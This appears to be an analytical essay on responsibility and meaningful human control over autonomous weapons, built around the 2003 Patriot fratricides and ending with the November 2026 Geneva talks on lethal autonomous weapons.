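After the Tornado's loss, according to Hawley, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it picked up Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

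The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account, which is different. In that account, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Both accounts say the command centre's order led to the launch, but they disagree about whether anyone there had decided to fire. Hawley, who later led the Army's study of how people and automation had worked together in these incidents, explains the mechanism better. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a faster missile.

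If Hawley is right, the safeguard contributed to the accident. The commanders had turned an ordinary preparatory step into the final approval, and the officer who took that step either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during about 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, which is only about one per 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of the eleven engagements. When real threats are this rare, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier are false, so a crew should question an alarm more than the system's general accuracy suggests.

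The board called the operating procedure largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are bad at supervising a system that almost never requires them to act. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about over-reliance on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but according to Hawley, similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

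Hawley's evidence supports changing the operator's task as well as her training. She needs information that does not come from the classifier, such as the flight plans of returning aircraft, and practice with cases where the computer is wrong. Requiring her to approve each shot without these mostly adds a delay.

### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

No member of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a charge or disciplinary action, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The American investigators found no negligence. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Hawley reports that in the F/A-18 case an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. White's father, an Air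 Force veteran, told The Washington Post, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

Philosophers were already asking whether some machines make it impossible to blame anyone fairly. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and influence it well enough.
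2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can do this.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does as a result of that learning, and the machine is not a moral agent that could be responsible in their place.

Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face the gap. Critics usually reply to his second step that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. The owner of a dog that has bitten before cannot say whom it will bite next, but she is still to blame if she lets it run loose in a playground. An engineer who knows that a learned controller sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks is in a similar position. The remaining gap is smaller and covers errors of a kind that careful testing gave nobody reason to expect.

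Robert Sparrow (2007) concludes in *Killer Robots* that it is wrong to deploy some autonomous weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, considers three candidates for responsibility, and argues that none can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned of the system's limits, and they cannot determine the choices it makes from its own experience. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not control which target the machine would choose. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

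One reply is that the officer is responsible for the decision to deploy. Commanders already answer for long-range artillery, although they cannot know where every shell will land. Sparrow argues that this comparison becomes less fair as the machine's choices depend less on its orders. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) reject his moral premise instead. Engineers build bridges to an agreed standard of safety. If a bridge collapses in a storm more severe than the standard requires it to withstand, perhaps nobody is to blame, but it was not wrong to build it. They argue that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and that governments must set and enforce the standard.

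The comparison with bridges is limited, because the people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, while civilians under attack usually gain nothing from the attacker's weapon. But Simpson and Müller are right that a technology is not wrong just because no one is to blame for the harm it causes. Sparrow's argument also applies only to machines that are too independent to count as tools but not developed enough to bear responsibility themselves.

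Unlike such a machine, the Patriot of 2003 used criteria that people had chosen and could have read and changed. Nobody was punished, but that does not show that nobody could fairly be held responsible. The Army had received warnings about the Patriot's automatic mode, and the identification system had repeatedly performed poorly in training exercises. Blame therefore falls most plausibly on the organisations and senior officials who had years to act, rather than on the crew, who had one minute.

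### Tracking and tracing

In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) note in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. The most influential philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a shoplifter who would put the goods back if she saw a guard is responding to reasons, unlike someone whose arm knocks a vase off a shelf during a seizure.

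Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control of a system, which includes the operators and the organisation as well as the machine. The system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

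One test of tracking is whether the battery would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. If the Tornado's encrypted transponder had worked, the computer would not have classified the aircraft as a missile, so the battery did respond to one reason for holding fire. But once the transponder failed, the battery treated a friendly aircraft on its published approach like an enemy missile. Planners knew the approach procedures and which missiles Iraq had, but neither fact affected the classification. The system therefore tracked the reason to protect troops much better than the reason to spare allied pilots.

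The crew did not correct this imbalance. If operators approve every target the computer proposes, their approval has no effect on which targets the weapon hits, so a person can press the button without the weapon responding to her reasons. Hawley says officials used to think little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" satisfied the Pentagon's requirement of "positive human control".

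Tracing depends on what each person could do and what they understood. The following table draws on Hawley and the British inquiry.

| Person | Power to prevent a mistaken shot | Understanding of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Crew that hit the Tornado | Could wait or refuse for about a minute | Knew the procedures but had little practice with false alarms |
| Tactical director in the F/A-18 case | Could leave the launchers on standby | Did not know, or forgot, that readying them would fire a missile |
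| Officials responsible for training and operating mode | Could change both before the war | Had warnings but did not act on them |
| Hawley | Could only advise | Had described the dangers in 1992 |

No one in the table clearly combined authority, understanding and acceptance of personal responsibility. The officials came closest, since they could have understood the danger if they had taken the warnings seriously. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* allows responsibility to lie that far back in the chain. *Machine Failing* (2024) also looks that far back, using the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support its theory that flaws in military acquisition and software development contribute to accidents.

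A weapon that fires without human approval for each shot might meet both conditions. Suppose a battery in automatic mode defends a stretch of coast against missiles. The authorities have closed the airspace, and engineers have set the battery's targeting criteria to match the missiles the enemy has. The battery switches itself off after an hour or as soon as an aircraft receives permission to enter. A commander who knows the test results decides whether to activate it and accepts responsibility for that decision. The battery could respond to the relevant reasons better than the crew in Kuwait did, and anyone investigating an accident would know whom to ask.

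Removing the approval button does not help by itself. A traditional landmine also works without approval, but it responds only to pressure, so it detonates the same way under a soldier in wartime and a farmer ten years later.

### Whose reasons, and how to measure them

Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that tracking must concern the reasons that justify an action, not the motives people happen to have. Otherwise, a weapon that carried out a commander's plan to massacre villagers would meet the tracking condition, because it would respond perfectly to his reasons. Veluwenkamp's version excludes the massacre but is harder to apply, because people disagree about what is justified. In the Tornado's case, the battery's crew had a reason to protect themselves and the pilots had a reason to expect protection from their allies.

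International humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). An engineer can start from these duties without first settling every dispute in moral philosophy, but deciding whether harm is disproportionate still requires a judgement about the particular attack.

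Tracking must also be measurable to guide design. Engineers could test a weapon on pairs of situations that differ in only one morally relevant fact, such as a missile and an aircraft on the same descending path, or a soldier before and after he raises his hands. The score would be the share of pairs in which the weapon's behaviour changes as it should. Such a test would have exposed the Patriot's weakness if it had included an aircraft with a failed transponder.

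The number of tests required is a serious obstacle. If a system passes N independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To show with the same confidence that a new system hits friendly aircraft in fewer than one sortie in 20,000, the rate in 2003, engineers would need about 60,000 realistic trials without a failure. Simulation can supply that many trials, but it can't guarantee that they resemble the next war, in which the enemy will try to create situations nobody tested. A low score could therefore be stronger evidence that a weapon is unfit than a high score would be that it is fit.

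Critics of tracing worry that an organisation will satisfy it by appointing someone to blame. An army could have a captain sign a form before each mission and make her the kind of scapegoat Elish described after the Tempe crash. The reprimand proposed for the tactical director came close to this. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

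Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires someone to understand the system, so a signature alone does not meet it. But a regulator can check a signature much more easily than a person's understanding. A stricter rule would require that the responsible officer has seen the test results, can refuse to deploy the weapon without harming her career, and has enough time to decide. It should also let investigators hold several people responsible, because an accident with as many contributing factors as the Tornado's is rarely one person's fault.

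### Gaining control by giving it away

In *The Control Paradox*, Ezio Di Nucci (2020) points out that people often delegate a task to gain more control over the result, then worry that they have lost control by delegating it. A traveller controls fewer of the vehicle's movements after handing over to an autopilot or a professional driver, but may be more certain of arriving.

Missile defence supports his claim. Hawley says that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex, and leaves too little time, for people to direct it themselves. A crew that insisted on doing so would control its launcher but could do almost nothing to stop missiles from hitting the troops. With the computer's help, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

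After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the change effectively took the Patriots out of the fight. They fired no more missiles during the campaign, and luckily Iraq presented no more targets. The extra human approval would have protected pilots but left troops exposed to missile attack.

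Delegation increases control only if the machine reliably does what someone wants, and only for that person. The Patriots gave commanders more control over incoming missiles, but the Tornado's crew, who had delegated nothing, lost control of their own safety. Di Nucci's argument is therefore a good reply to people who want a human decision before every shot, but it does not show that a particular weapon is safe to trust.

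### "Judgement" or "control"

Governments have argued about similar questions in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A News describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention in either step. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

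Many states want a rule that requires meaningful human control. The United States has resisted this wording, which it considers subjective and ambiguous, according to Liu and Xu. The Pentagon issued its own rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

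The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against objects arriving too fast or in too large numbers for people to handle. A Patriot battery in automatic mode protecting a base from missiles would seem to qualify. The exemption is reasonable for a saturation attack, but the battery that hit the Tornado was also defending itself against what looked like a missile. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing against the actual threat, which was among the things missing in 2003.

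In the American view, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, even if nobody approves the individual shot. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the American delegation argued that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This is fairly close to tracking, but it refers to what commanders intend rather than what would justify their actions. Supporters of the word "control" fear that a single judgement before the mission could excuse anything that happens afterwards. A draft that the expert group discussed in May 2025 used both words in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states can accept and still disagree about what it requires.

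Requiring human "control" or "judgement" would not have been enough to resolve the Patriot cases. The crew that hit the Tornado had control, since they could have refused to fire, and the officials who chose the operating procedures had exercised judgement, though badly. More specific duties would have helped more, such as adapting the criteria to the local threat, keeping a battery in contact with its headquarters, and telling everyone which mode the launchers are in.

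### Geneva, November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Ukraine, which is at war, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. All 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block it.

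The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. The conference never reviewed how states apply the existing convention, although that was its official purpose.

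The parties agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will develop the text and make recommendations on its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the instrument could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, and that states would decide at the end (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

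Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It also pointed out that in a UN resolution the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. That is many more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules soon, perhaps because it is easier to support an instrument whose legal status remains open.

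Supporters of a treaty argue that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, and the UN human rights office warns that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly acquire weapons that target people. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already applies to autonomous weapons, but it does not specify how much testing a weapon needs or who must understand its limits. The Patriot cases suggest that armies do not always resolve these questions themselves.

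China has taken a position between the two camps. In a 2022 paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they are running and that they evolve by themselves. Almost no weapon that a military would want to buy would meet this definition. A Patriot battery would remain legal even if its crew approved every target without thinking, because they could have stopped it.

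InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials have suggested that states wanting stricter rules negotiate outside the convention. States did this for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Doing so again would remove the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither of the earlier treaties.
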